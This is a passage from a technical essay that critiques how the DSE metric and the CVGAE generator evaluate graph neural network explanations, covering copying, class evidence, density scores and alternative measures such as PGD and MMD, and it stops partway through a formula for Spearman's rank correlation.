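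Near-certain predictions cause another problem. If the real predictions all lie between 0.9999 and 1, the balls are tiny, and a surrogate with a prediction of 0.99 counts as a miss. A fixed radius, such as 0.05, would avoid this.

These measures also need many real graphs that share the same subgraph, but a dataset usually provides only one. Pooling predictions from the whole dataset doesn't solve this, because a generator that turned every house into a cycle and every cycle into a house could still produce the right overall mix of predictions. For TR3, a researcher could run the program that built the dataset many times and keep the graphs that contain a given small subgraph, weighting each graph by the chance of drawing that subgraph from it.

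This extra work would also help test CVGAE, whose encoder receives the full graph. A generator that copied the original would get perfect fidelity, energy and calibration scores. But if the original contained a house, all its surrogates would too, and comparing them with real house and cycle graphs that share the subgraph would give a coverage of only 0.5.

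## Can a poor generator score well?

A generator that always returned the original graph, whatever subgraph it started from, would get a fidelity of 0. Its validity would be 0.520 on TR3 and 0.574 on MNIST superpixels, the same as a perfect generator's. A generator can also raise its scores by adding class evidence that the explanation lacked, or by producing odd graphs that the target model classifies with confidence.

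### Returning the original graph

DSE would be useless if the generator simply copied the full graph. Every explanation on TR3, even a single edge of the random tree, would receive the full graph's importance, about 0.958, so all explainers would tie. Yet a copy meets the requirements that Wu and colleagues set for surrogates, because it contains the subgraph, preserves the subgraph's information about the class and follows the data distribution.

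Partial copying is harder to spot. Suppose a generator returns the original graph a third of the time and otherwise produces junk that the target model labels "cycle", as the TR3 classifier did with many cut-out subgraphs. Suppose also that the three classes are equally common and that the model always assigns probability 1 to the correct class of a real graph. The average importance of the surrogates is then 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.556, which gives a validity of 0.118. For a house graph, the mean prediction is 1/3 for "house" and 2/3 for "cycle", so the squared differences add up to 0.889. The same holds for crane graphs, while cycle graphs contribute 0, so the average over the three classes gives a fidelity score of 0.593. CVGAE's scores on TR3 are 0.165 and 0.598, so a generator that has learned nothing about trees or motifs could come close to both.

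The DSE paper doesn't make clear whether CVGAE can copy the original graph when it is scored. Wu and colleagues write only that the frozen generator draws surrogates from p(G_s*|Z), where Z denotes the node vectors, and they don't explain how they obtain Z. The only encoder they define takes the full graph as an input, so the original is probably still available. Their released code should show what the encoder receives during scoring.

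Wu and colleagues' results for explainers suggest that CVGAE copies little. Copying whole graphs would raise the importance of every explanation, good or bad, so the lowest-scoring explainer's average gives a rough upper limit on copying. On TR3, that average was 38.6 percent. If the surrogates that weren't copies did no better than guessing, at 33.3 percent, about 8 percent of surrogates could have been copies. On MNIST superpixels, the averages for all six explainers lay between 10.8 and 12.3 percent, against about 10 percent for guessing, so only about 1 percent could have been copies. These limits would be higher if the other surrogates did worse than guessing. They also assume that the same procedure was used for the explainers as for the generator scores. Still, results this close to chance would be unlikely if the encoder leaked the class freely.

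A generator can also copy from memory. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied the network that Frye and colleagues trained to predict averages directly. In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, they proved that the training error is lowest when the network averages the model's predictions over the training rows that share the known values. If only one row has those values, the average is the model's prediction on that row, so the network returns the right answer without having received the full row. In their experiment with census data, the squared error was 0.0136 on people in the training set and 0.0278 on others. A fidelity score computed on training data can therefore look about twice as good as it should. Wu and colleagues don't say whether they scored the generators on graphs kept out of training.

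The obvious control is to withhold the original and score only new graphs. Where that would require rebuilding the generator, a researcher could test for leakage directly with the following method, which is a proposal and has not been published. The program that built TR3 can make three graphs from the same random tree by attaching a house to one copy, a cycle to another and a crane to the third. The researcher gives the generator the same piece of the tree three times, each time with a different full graph in the encoder. The average prediction should stay the same if the generator relies on the subgraph alone, but would change from "house" to "cycle" to "crane" if it copies the original. With 50 surrogates per graph, sampling noise could shift one average by about 0.07, but over a hundred trees the noise would shrink to below 0.01, so even slight leakage would be detectable.

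### Adding the evidence for the class

In the example by Fang and colleagues, the generator adds the amino group that causes mutations to a harmless chlorine group, so the "mutagenic" prediction is wrongly attributed to the chlorine. The removal test fails on the same molecule because the model also predicts "mutagenic" for the chlorine fragment alone, which contains nothing mutagenic.

Neither score would flag this generator. The original molecule contained an amino group too, so the predictions on the original and on the surrogates agree, and fidelity is close to 0. Validity starts from the ground-truth explanation, the amino group, and never involves the chlorine fragment. The generator is also statistically correct, since every molecule with chlorine in this dataset also has an amino group.

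Whether chlorine's high importance is correct depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who knows only that a molecule from this dataset contains chlorine should expect the model to predict "mutagenic". This is useful for screening partly identified molecules, where the aim is to learn what the fragment implies about the rest of the molecule. But a chemist who plans to replace the chlorine wants to know whether the model's prediction would change, and it would not.

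The two purposes lead to different numbers. Imagine a simplified dataset in which half of the molecules have both groups and half have neither, and a model that outputs 1 if there is an amino group and 0 otherwise. Before anything is known, the average prediction is 0.5. Shapley values divide the remaining 0.5 between the groups when a molecule has both:

| How the unknown group is filled in | Average prediction given chlorine | Shapley value of chlorine | Shapley value of the amino group |
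|---|---|---|---|
| To match the known group, as in the data | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Without regard to the known group | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first row describes the data together with the model, and the second describes the model alone. But the second row requires predictions on molecules with chlorine and no amino group, which were absent from the training data.

Researchers disagree about which row is right. Yeh and colleagues report that Adler and colleagues (2018) considered it a merit to credit a feature the model doesn't respond to, while Merrick and Taly (2020) and Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) considered it a flaw. An auditor might agree with Adler and colleagues. If a lending model receives an applicant's sex but relies on another feature that closely tracks it, the first method reveals the connection, while the second gives sex a value of zero. Others have suggested choosing according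 to the application.

Yeh and colleagues proposed a compromise. They fill in the unknown features with fixed values and multiply the model's output by the probability density of the resulting input, so that unrealistic inputs count for little. They tested the method on photographs by removing the pixels it ranked highest and measuring the model's remaining output, where lower is better. Ignoring the data distribution gave the best result, 0.504, against 0.549 for the compromise and 0.556 for filling in according to the data. When they measured the output multiplied by the density, the compromise scored best, with 0.207 against 0.270 and 0.348. Each of these two methods did best on the measure that matched its own definition of importance. Filling in according to the data came last on both, but neither measure was based on its definition, so the experiment couldn't show which of the three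 was best.

The objection is hard to dismiss for DSE. Wu and colleagues want to inspect the target model's decision-making and measure the causal effect of a subgraph on its prediction. Both aims concern the model, and by that standard the chlorine result is wrong. But they also write that importance should reflect the "discriminative information" a subgraph carries, which fits the other purpose better, and chlorine carries plenty of that information in this dataset. A paper that uses DSE should state which purpose the metric serves, because the same score can be right for one and wrong for the other.

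### What the ablation shows about class evidence

CVGAE might add class evidence more readily than other generators, because its contrastive loss uses the class labels. The table compares the complete generator with the two reduced versions and adds the share of the gap between bare explanations and full graphs that each closed:

| Version of CVGAE | TR3: VAL | TR3: gap closed | MNIST: VAL | MNIST: gap closed |
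|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.165 | 32% | 0.144 | 25% |
| Without the contrastive loss | 0.068 | 13% | 0.038 | 7% |
| Without the discriminator's slope penalty | 0.035 | 7% | 0.078 | 14% |

Removing the contrastive loss cuts validity by more than half on TR3 and by almost three quarters on MNIST superpixels. The drop on TR3 is odd because once the generator has the whole motif, it only needs to add a random tree, which carries no information about the class. A loss for learning class differences shouldn't help much with that. One explanation is that the loss leads the generator to add more structure typical of the class, such as a second house or extra edges, which would make the surrogates easier to classify but no more realistic.

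But removing the slope penalty, which has nothing to do with class labels, lowers validity on TR3 even more than removing the contrastive loss does. The contrastive loss may therefore help mainly by stabilizing training, a benefit Wu and colleagues also mention. Every version in the table also uses class labels, because the discriminator receives the label along with each graph. The higher validity could plausibly come from added class evidence, but the ablation can't rule out a general improvement in the generator.

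Scoring subgraphs that carry no class information would separate the two possibilities. This is again a proposal. On TR3, pieces of the random tree would serve, cut to the same number of edges as the explanations. The table gives the average probability of "house" that an accurate target model should assign to the surrogates of such pieces, if the classes are equally common:

| Generator | Piece from a house graph | Piece from a cycle graph | Piece from a crane graph |
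|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Copies the original | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always adds a house | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Makes junk that the model labels "cycle" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The results have to be separated by class because, averaged over all graphs, the importance of each graph's own class is 0.33 for the correct generator, the one that always adds a house, and the one that makes junk.

A stricter test would be to have the generator complete a subgraph from the wrong class, such as a cycle, and check whether the probability of "house" rises above its value for the bare cycle. A correct completion leaves the cycle as the only motif, so the probability should stay near zero. If it rises, the generator is adding house-like structure or damaging the cycle, perhaps by drawing extra edges between the cycle's nodes.

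Scoring uninformative subgraphs would also help on data without ground truth. The explanation of the negative film review received an importance of 0.913 after completion. If random selections of the same number of edges from that sentence averaged 0.90, the explanation would have contributed almost nothing, whereas an average of 0.50 would make its high score much more meaningful.

These controls can't resolve the chlorine case, because the generator correctly follows the data there. The researcher has to test the model on molecules that break the pattern, for example by replacing the amino group in a real molecule with something harmless and keeping the chlorine. Fang and colleagues' metric similarly holds the explanation fixed and perturbs the rest.

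### Exploiting the target model's weaknesses

An adversarial input has been altered slightly so that a classifier gives a wrong or overconfident answer, although a person would see no relevant change. Surrogates could similarly raise the probability of "house" through a quirk of the target model rather than by looking like real house graphs.

A poor generator could score well on BA2Motif because at least one network that Fontanesi and colleagues trained on it appears to tell houses from cycles by average degree, which is slightly higher for houses. A faithful completion of a house adds 20 edges. If a generator added 24, the average degree would be 2.4, and a network with a simple threshold would predict "house" with certainty. For cycles, the generator could leave out a few edges to stay below the threshold. This generator would have higher validity than one that aims for the right number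 of edges and sometimes misses by one, but its graphs would be less realistic.

CVGAE is unlikely to learn to exploit the target model's quirks, because its training losses never use that model's predictions. However, Wu and colleagues examined how CVGAE's settings affect the two scores, and choosing settings by those scores could favour a version that happens to fit the quirks. The risk would be much greater for a generator trained to maximise validity directly.

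Research on images offers a check. Visual counterfactual methods alter a photograph until a classifier changes its answer, so they search for exactly the kind of change that can turn out to be adversarial. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, test each successful change on a second classifier. They make this classifier by distillation, which means training a new network to reproduce the first one's outputs, and they start it from different random weights. The non-adversarial rate is the share of changed predictions that also change on the second network:

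NA = (number of inputs that change both predictions) / (number that change the original model's prediction)

A trick that depends on the exact weights of the first network should fail on the second, whereas a real smile should count as a smile for both. In one experiment, the classifier had to tell smiling faces from serious ones, and the researchers had added a copyright tag that mostly appeared on one of the two classes. The last column multiplies the first two:

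| Method | Changes the original prediction | Non-adversarial rate | Changes both, share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCE | 94.0% | 100% | 94.0% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 11.0% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.5% |
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 19.0% |

Without the check, DiME looks almost as good as SCE, and ACE comes last. With it, ACE moves up to second and DiME loses nearly nine tenths of its successes. All four methods use a diffusion model to keep the images realistic, so realism alone didn't prevent the problem. Bender and colleagues explain that classifiers can have erratic spots even among realistic images. The generative model does help, though. Without it, SCE's non-adversarial rate on a simple dataset of grey squares fell from 96.1 to 41.4 percent.

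SCE is the researchers' own method, and it searches using a distilled copy of the classifier. That may give it an advantage in a test that also uses a distilled copy.

In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) add the non-adversarial flip rate, which divides by the number of original images and not just the number of successes, so a method can't raise it by attempting only easy changes. They also point out that neither rate detects a pattern that fools every classifier trained on the same data. SCE seems to provide an example. When it changed hair colour in photographs of faces, its non-adversarial rate was 96.5 percent, but it often painted masks and textures that no real face would have. DiDAE, the new method in the 2026 paper, had a rate of only 82.7 percent.

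They give more weight to a practical test, in which they retrain the flawed classifier on the altered images and measure what share of its errors disappears. On the hair-colour task, DiDAE's images removed 35.5 percent of the errors and SCE's removed 23.4 percent, although SCE's figure comes from a single run. On the grey squares, SCE did better on both the non-adversarial rate and the practical test. A high non-adversarial rate is therefore useful evidence, but it doesn't show that the changes are meaningful.

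The BA2Motif example has the same weakness. A second network of the same type might well learn the same threshold on average degree and accept the surplus edges too, while a different type of network might rely on the motif and reject them.

Counterfactuals that work on the original model may fail on independently trained ones. *AVCG* (Duell, Jimenez Rodriguez and Albarracin, 2026) measures cross-model validity, the share of five separately trained networks on which an altered input still gets the intended prediction. For a method published by Schut and colleagues in 2021, every counterfactual worked on the original model for both breast cancer and heart disease data, but cross-model validity was 66.2 percent for breast cancer and 99.7 percent for heart disease. How well a method's counterfactuals carry over to other models can therefore depend heavily on the dataset.

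This measure suits people who want advice that will still hold after a company retrains its model. It is less suitable for judging explanations of one model, because two networks can reach the same accuracy with different rules, and an accurate explanation of the first may then fail on the second. A distilled network is better for DSE because it learns to imitate the target model, including any unusual rule the model follows on real graphs.

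Adapting the check to DSE would be simple, though nobody seems to have tried it. A researcher could distil the target model several times, using only real graphs, and compare the networks' average predictions on the same surrogates. Suppose the target model gives the surrogates an average importance of 0.90 and the distilled networks give them 0.60, while all of them give full graphs 0.96. Then about 0.30 of the importance depends on quirks of the target model. The comparison should use full graphs as the reference rather than bare explanations, because training didn't determine the networks' outputs on bare explanations. Those outputs can differ arbitrarily between networks, so subtracting them would add noise.

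Even a good score on new data doesn't guarantee correct importance values, as Yeh and colleagues showed by corrupting an estimator. They trained a classifier to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 and made it biased by adding a term for sex to the incomes in the data. They then trained a regression network to estimate the classifier's average prediction from partial information about a person, and retrained it to hide the bias while keeping its outputs on realistic inputs about the same. The network's squared error on new people, the same measure as fidelity, went from 0.0278 to 0.0277, but the Shapley value of sex fell by more than half.

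The same trick might not work on CVGAE, because the corrupted network estimated averages directly and didn't generate completed inputs. But the result shows that two estimators with practically the same fidelity can disagree about whether a model is biased. A researcher could look for such disagreement by training several generators from scratch and comparing both their scores and the importance each one gives to the same explanations.

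## What can be measured when nobody can say which features define a class?

Computing validity requires marking the part of each input that determines its class. This is easy on TR3, because the program that builds a house graph also attaches the house, so its location is known. The film reviews in Graph-SST2 are labelled "positive" or "negative", but no comparable part of a sentence makes it negative.

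The sentiment of a review depends on how its words combine. In "is more of an ordeal than an amusement", a reader who had to pick one word would probably pick "ordeal", but swapping the two nouns makes the review positive. Similarly, "funny" suggests praise, but "isn't funny" suggests criticism. Context also matters, since "terrifying" is praise for a horror film but a complaint about a cartoon for small children. A house motif, by contrast, indicates the "house" class in every TR3 graph that contains it.

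Measuring validity also requires assuming that nothing outside the marked part affects the class. Meeting this condition safely may require marking the whole review, which would leave the generator nothing to complete.

### The density score

Wu and colleagues therefore replaced importance with a measure of how typical a graph looks. They started from embeddings of the training graphs, which are lists of numbers that a network uses to describe each graph. To these they fitted a Gaussian mixture model, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions:

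p(h) = Σ_k w_k N(h; μ_k, Σ_k)

Here h is an embedding, and each component k has a weight w_k, a centre μ_k and a covariance Σ_k that describes its width and shape. A graph's density score, GMM(G), is the logarithm of p at its embedding. On Graph-SST2, VAL is the average rise in this score when the generator completes random subgraphs:

VAL = E_G E_{G_s}[GMM(G_s*) − GMM(G_s)]

On TR3 and MNIST superpixels, VAL measures the gain in the target model's prediction of the right class. The new formula has the same name but doesn't include a class, so a generator could turn every negative review into a typical positive one without lowering its density score.

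The units differ as well. A probability can rise by at most 1, while a log-likelihood can rise without limit, so CVGAE's VAL of 21.8 on Graph-SST2 doesn't mean that it works better there than on TR3, where its VAL is 0.165. With natural logarithms, a rise of 21.8 multiplies the density by about three billion. The typical size of these rises depends on the embeddings and the mixture, but Wu and colleagues don't specify the network that produced the embeddings, the embedding dimension or the number of mixture components.

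The result depends on which network supplies the embeddings. Embeddings from the target model would show whether that model represents surrogates much as it represents real data, which is what DSE requires. Embeddings from CVGAE's own encoder might bias the comparison in CVGAE's favour.

The ablation supports the view that the density score depends little on class evidence. Removing the contrastive loss, which trains CVGAE to separate the classes, lowers VAL only from 21.8 to 21.4 on Graph-SST2, but it sharply lowers validity on the other two datasets.

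### Scores above those of real graphs

The table gives the density scores for Graph-SST2. Wu and colleagues report only VAL for the two reduced versions of CVGAE, so the density scores for those versions are VAL plus 24.0, the score of the bare subgraphs.

| Graphs | Density score | VAL | Difference from real graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real graphs | 35.3 | – | 0 |
| Bare random subgraphs | 24.0 | – | −11.3 |
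| Random completion | 38.8 | 14.8 | +3.5 |
| VGAE | 37.6 | 13.6 | +2.3 |
| ARGVA | 31.0 | 7.0 | −4.3 |
| CVGAE | 45.8 | 21.8 | +10.5 |
| CVGAE without the contrastive loss | 45.4 | 21.4 | +10.1 |
| CVGAE without the slope penalty | 35.3 | 11.3 | 0 |

Wu and colleagues treat a higher VAL as better and conclude that CVGAE performs best. But by the same standard, adding edges at random scores higher than two trained generators, VGAE and ARGVA. Three of the four generators also produce graphs that look more typical of the dataset than the graphs in it do.

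A perfect generator would not do this. Its surrogates would have the same mix as real graphs, as on TR3, so their average density score would be 35.3 and its VAL would be 11.3. Here, nobody needs to know which features determine the class to set the target.

CVGAE's VAL is almost twice that of a perfect generator, meaning its surrogates score nearly as far above real graphs as the bare subgraphs score below them. The version of CVGAE without the slope penalty matches the perfect generator's VAL exactly, although its score is treated as a failure in the ablation.

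### Why the most likely point is not a typical one

A single Gaussian shows how a graph can score higher than real data and still be unrealistic. In d dimensions, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction, the log-density is:

log p(h) = −(d/2) log(2πσ²) − ‖h − μ‖² / (2σ²)

The last term is zero at the centre. For a random sample, the squared distance from the centre is a sum of d squared deviations that average σ² each, so it is about dσ² and the last term is about d/2. The centre therefore scores about d/2 higher than a typical sample, or about 128 higher in 256 dimensions. The density near the centre is high, but there is so little space there that fewer than one sample in 10^35 lies within half the typical distance of the centre.

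A generator that produced the same perfectly average graph every time would therefore score d/2 higher than real data. How serious CVGAE's excess of 10.5 is depends on the embedding dimension d, which is unknown. If the embeddings followed a single Gaussian, an excess of 10.5 in 21 dimensions would mean that every surrogate lay exactly at the centre. In 256 dimensions, it would mean that the surrogates' average squared distance from the centre was only about 8 percent too small.

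Random completion may score well for the same reason. In a graph neural network, each extra edge mixes information from one word into another, so edges scattered across a sentence could blend its words and move the embedding towards the average review. One test would be to add random edges to complete graphs of real reviews. If their density score rose above 35.3, the blending would be raising it.

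Research on images found the same problem with likelihoods. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) concluded that likelihood alone can't identify which inputs resemble the training data. In the best-known example, a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to its training photographs.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed the Gaussian's behaviour as an explanation. Samples fall in the typical set, the region where the log-density is close to its average, and this region need not include the points of highest density. The paper gives the example of a model of clothing pictures that assigned an all-black image the highest density of any input tested but never generated one.

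This explanation may be incomplete for images. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) raises the possibility that the models' densities are wrong far from the training data. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the problem as most common when the unfamiliar data are simpler than the training data.

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross et al., 2024) illustrates its account with a Gaussian mixture, the kind of model the density score uses. Nearly all samples come from a component that is wide (σ) in two directions and thin (ε) in the third. A small share δ comes from a distant component that is wide in only one direction and thin in the other two. The density is higher at the centre of the rare component than at the centre of the common one whenever ε is smaller than about σδ. For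 example, if δ is 0.001, σ is 1 and ε is 0.0001, the rare component produces one sample in a thousand, but the density at its centre is about ten times that at the centre of the common component. A mixture fitted to reviews could develop such a rare component if a few training reviews had nearly identical embeddings.

Likelihood is still an unreliable measure of image quality in newer generators. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) searched for the images that diffusion models rate most likely and found blurry pictures and cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) kept the 10,000 most likely of 12,000 generated images and found that this favoured simple images with clean backgrounds over good ones.

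The closest parallel to the density score is in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), which fitted Gaussian mixtures to an image classifier's features. Making the mixture fit the data less well improved its ability to recognise images from another dataset. The paper argues that an input's density under the data can't show whether the input came from another source, because the answer also depends on how likely that source is to produce it. For DSE, the other source is the generator.

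### Distance from the real-data score

The simplest fix is to measure the absolute difference between the average scores of the surrogates and real graphs, which requires no new model. On the published numbers, VGAE is closest of the four main generators, with a difference of 2.3, followed by random completion at 3.5, ARGVA at 4.3 and CVGAE at 10.5. This moves CVGAE from first place under VAL to last, and VGAE from third to first.

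Nalisnick and colleagues turned this distance into a statistical test. For a batch of M inputs, they compute:

| −(1/M) Σ_m log p(x_m) − H |

H is the average of −log p over the training data. The threshold for a suspicious distance is set by repeatedly drawing batches of M real inputs that the model didn't train on and recording each batch's distance. A new batch fails if its distance exceeds 99 percent of those recorded.

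Batch size matters because log-densities vary a lot between individual graphs. In a 256-dimensional Gaussian, their standard deviation is about 11, so an excess of 10.5 would be unremarkable for one graph. The average over 1,000 independent graphs would have a standard error of about 0.4, so even VGAE's difference of 2.3 would be easy to detect.

However, a bad generator can match the average if, for instance, half of its surrogates score 45 and the other half 25.6. Comparing the full distributions of scores would reveal this, but it wouldn't reveal a generator that kept producing the same few graphs with ordinary scores. Nalisnick and colleagues also found that their test's success on the same pair of datasets varied drastically with the model used to compute the likelihoods.

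CVGAE without the slope penalty has an average that exactly matches the real-data score of 35.3, but its fidelity on Graph-SST2 is the worst of all six generators and versions. Distance from the real-data score can therefore rule out a generator, but it can't establish that one is good.

### Comparing a set of surrogates with a set of real graphs

A two-sample comparison uses more than one number per graph. The Fréchet distance, common in image research, compares the means and covariances of two sets of embeddings:

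‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^{1/2})

The Fréchet distance, whose best-known version image researchers abbreviate as FID (for Fréchet inception distance, not fidelity), would correct the density score's main fault. If every surrogate had the average embedding, the means would agree but the surrogates' covariance would be zero, so the distance would be dσ² in the Gaussian example. The generator that beats real data by d/2 on density would therefore do badly on this distance.

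Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, tested this distance on altered images. On photographs of faces, the method with the most realistic results scored best. On handwritten digits, a method whose tiny changes left the intended digit hard to recognise scored 50, better than the 91 scored by a method that produced clearer digits.

Researchers who build graph generators more often use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It requires a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two graphs are, and compares the similarity within each set with the similarity between the sets:

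MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] − 2E[k(x, y)] + E[k(y, y′)]

Here x and x′ are real graphs, and y and y′ are generated ones. Capital One's *Understanding counterfactual generation using MMD* applies MMD to counterfactual explanations. The value of MMD depends on the kernel, so a score has no meaning by itself. In *PolyGraph Discrepancy*, Krimmel, Hartout and colleagues (2025) also found MMD unreliable with 20 to 40 test graphs, the usual number in this field.

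Their alternative, PolyGraph Discrepancy (PGD), trains a classifier to tell real graphs from generated ones. It describes each graph by features such as the number of edges at each node or counts of small patterns. TabPFN, the pre-trained network for tables, then estimates the probability D(G) that a graph is real. On graphs held out from training, PGD is the square root of:

1 + ½ E_real[log₂ D(G)] + ½ E_generated[log₂(1 − D(G))]

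If the classifier can only guess, D is always 0.5 and PGD is 0. If it separates the two sets perfectly, PGD is 1. A classifier that is 80 percent sure of every answer and right 80 percent of the time gives a PGD of about 0.53. Cross-validation selects the type of feature that best separates them.

Krimmel and colleagues tested PGD on a generator of planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges. When they varied the number of generation steps, PGD's correlation with the share of generated graphs that were planar had a magnitude of 0.99, compared with 0.71 to 0.83 for MMD. PGD stabilised at about 256 graphs. On a protein dataset with only 92 test graphs, its standard deviation reached 0.115 for one generator.

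Graph-SST2 has enough graphs, but the standard features don't record words. Moving the link of "n't" from "funny" to another word could reverse a review's sentiment while hardly changing the structure. Krimmel and colleagues tested a related change by swapping the endpoints of pairs of edges, which leaves every node's number of edges the same. Two versions of MMD detected this change poorly, while PGD could use other features. PGD would need features that record which words are linked to detect a misplaced "n't".

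PGD can also be so sensitive that it fails to rank generators. If the relations in every real review form a tree, one extra edge is enough to identify a surrogate. All the generators might then score close to 1, however much they differed in quality. A low score is also ambiguous, because PGD estimates only a lower bound on the true difference and the classifier may have missed something.

These comparisons don't test whether a surrogate suits the subgraph it came from, so a generator that copied the original graph would pass them. To keep the graphs independent, the researcher should also use only one surrogate per original and compare the surrogates with real graphs from other reviews.

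### Reconstruction by an autoencoder

An autoencoder trained on real data should reconstruct familiar inputs well and strange ones badly, so its error can serve as a measure of realism. One version, IM1, uses a separate autoencoder for each class. For an altered input c that should now belong to class q instead of p, it is:

IM1(c) = ‖c − AE_q(c)‖² / (‖c − AE_p(c)‖² + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and a low IM1 means that c fits class q better than class p. Surrogates should keep their class, so for them q would be the review's own class and p the opposite one. IM1 requires class labels, which Graph-SST2 has, but not annotations of the words responsible for them. Unlike the density score, IM1 would respond if a generator turned a negative review into a positive one.

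IM1's weakness is that simple inputs are easy to reconstruct. Hvilshøj and colleagues examined IM1 and a companion score, IM2, which compares reconstructions by a class's own autoencoder with those by an autoencoder trained on all classes. An almost black image received a better IM2 score than a readable 8. On faces, both scores were nearly the same for all three methods tested, and the method with the most realistic faces came last by a small margin.

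IM2 also depends on how the researcher scales the pixels. On digits, one of the weaker methods scored 0.0053 with pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5, while the best method scored 0.0147 with values from 0 to 1. Someone comparing these two scores would choose the weaker method, even though the best method won under each scaling.

Graphs would bring a further problem. VGAE and ARGVA are autoencoders, so an evaluator with a similar design could share their limitations and therefore easily reconstruct their surrogates.

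*If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 100 counterfactual methods and recommended a different measure, the local outlier factor. It compares how crowded the data are around a point and around that point's neighbours, and is about 1 when the two match. The centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian also scores about 1, so the measure wouldn't favour overly average graphs as the density score does, but it wouldn't detect them either. Keane and colleagues also warn that these measures mainly identify bad counterfactuals. An input that fits the data may still be implausible to a person.

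### A language model's likelihood

A language model can estimate how natural a sentence is. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, used this check on SST-2, the collection of reviews behind Graph-SST2. They replaced the words an explainer had marked as important, using either an editing model or cruder substitutes. They counted an edited sentence as out-of-distribution if its negative log-likelihood exceeded the 99th percentile for 200 original sentences.

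The results depended heavily on which model did the scoring. When a mask symbol replaced the marked words, 93 to 99 percent of sentences exceeded the threshold with a general instruction-following version of the language model Gemma, but at most 0.5 percent did with a version fine-tuned on sentiment. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh attribute the difference to fine-tuning, which makes a model less sensitive to features of language that don't matter for its task. Sentences from the editing models mostly stayed within the threshold with both versions, though 6 to 11 percent of one editor's sentences exceeded it with the general version.

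The density score on Graph-SST2 could have a similar weakness. If its embeddings come from the sentiment classifier, they may have lost the details needed to detect an ungrammatical graph.

The threshold also rejects sentences only for being too unlikely, so a generator that filled every gap with bland, common phrases would pass. A second threshold for sentences that are too likely would fix this, but a fluent completion could still have the wrong sentiment.

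CVGAE poses a more basic problem because it generates only edges, not words. All surrogates of a given subgraph contain the same words, whether or not those include the words the explanation left out, so a language model would give them all the same likelihood. A parser, which recovers the grammatical relations in a sentence, could score the edges instead. But a sentence's words usually allow only one or two sensible analyses, so the best-scoring surrogate would often be a copy of the original. Using a language model's likelihood would require a generator that writes text, such as the one in input marginalization.

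### Asking people to mark the words

Annotators could mark rationales, the words and links that justify each label. The original validity formula would then work on reviews, with rationales in place of the motif.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh chose datasets without such annotations because they wanted to learn how the model makes its predictions, not how people would. Their objection is weaker for validity, which is a measure of the generator. For that purpose, a rationale must contain enough evidence for the class, but it doesn't have to match the model's reasoning. A second group of readers could check the evidence by guessing the sentiment from the marked words alone. The volunteers in Wu and colleagues' user study only chose among the explainers' explanations, so their answers can't serve as rationales.

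People may also disagree about how much to mark. One annotator might mark only "ordeal", while another also marks "more of" and "than". The shorter rationale leaves more for the generator to restore, so the same generator could get different validity scores from the two sets of annotations.

Even agreed rationales might not reveal differences between the generators on this dataset. Without any completion, explanations containing a fifth of the edges receive an average importance of 89 to 96 percent from the target model. If rationales score as high, completion can add at most about 11 percentage points, and the differences between generators would probably be smaller.

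### Training a classifier on the surrogates

Researchers can also test for class-defining features without identifying them. They train a new classifier only on generated examples and measure its accuracy on real ones. If the generated examples lack those features or combine them wrongly, the classifier should do badly.

*DifCluE* (Jain, Sangroya and Vig, 2025) reports this measure, called substitutability, for two methods that alter photographs of faces. A classifier trained on images from DISSECT, the older method, classified 91.9 percent of real images correctly, compared with 88.1 percent for one trained on images from DifCluE, the paper's own method. DifCluE had the better Fréchet distance, at 9.26 compared with 11.0 for DISSECT, where lower is better. Images that resemble the data more closely are therefore not always more useful for learning the classes, which is another reason not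 to treat the density score as a version of validity.

On Graph-SST2, each surrogate would take the label of the review it came from. The main danger is that the classifier could learn the sentiment from the words and ignore the generated edges. Every generator, including random completion, would then score well. Training another classifier on the bare subgraphs would show how much accuracy the words alone provide, and only an improvement over that baseline would be evidence for the generator.

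A generator that copies the original graphs would get an excellent result, so the encoder must not receive those graphs. Exaggerated evidence is harder to exclude. On TR3, a classifier trained on surrogates with two houses might recognise houses perfectly well, although no real graph has two. PGD could detect this exaggeration because the extra house changes the graph's structure.

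## Do better generator scores lead to better judgements of explanations?

Validity, fidelity and the density score don't directly measure whether a generator helps researchers tell good explanations from bad ones. Testing this directly requires explanations whose quality researchers can establish independently. Wu and colleagues ran such a test with six explainers. They ranked the explainers by DSE and by removal, then compared both rankings with an independent reference.

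### Six explainers, ranked two ways

On TR3 and MNIST superpixels, the reference was precision, the share of an explainer's selected edges that belong to the ground-truth explanation. On Graph-SST2, volunteers judged the explanations.

Two of the explainers, SA and Grad-CAM, use gradients, which measure how much the model's output changes when the input changes slightly. GNNExplainer searches for a small set of edges that preserves the prediction. CXPlain estimates the effect of leaving a feature out, and Screener adds edges one at a time according to their effect on the prediction. PGM-Explainer perturbs the graph at random and fits a statistical model to the results.

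Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement between two rankings. With six items, it is:

R = 1 − Σ d² / 35

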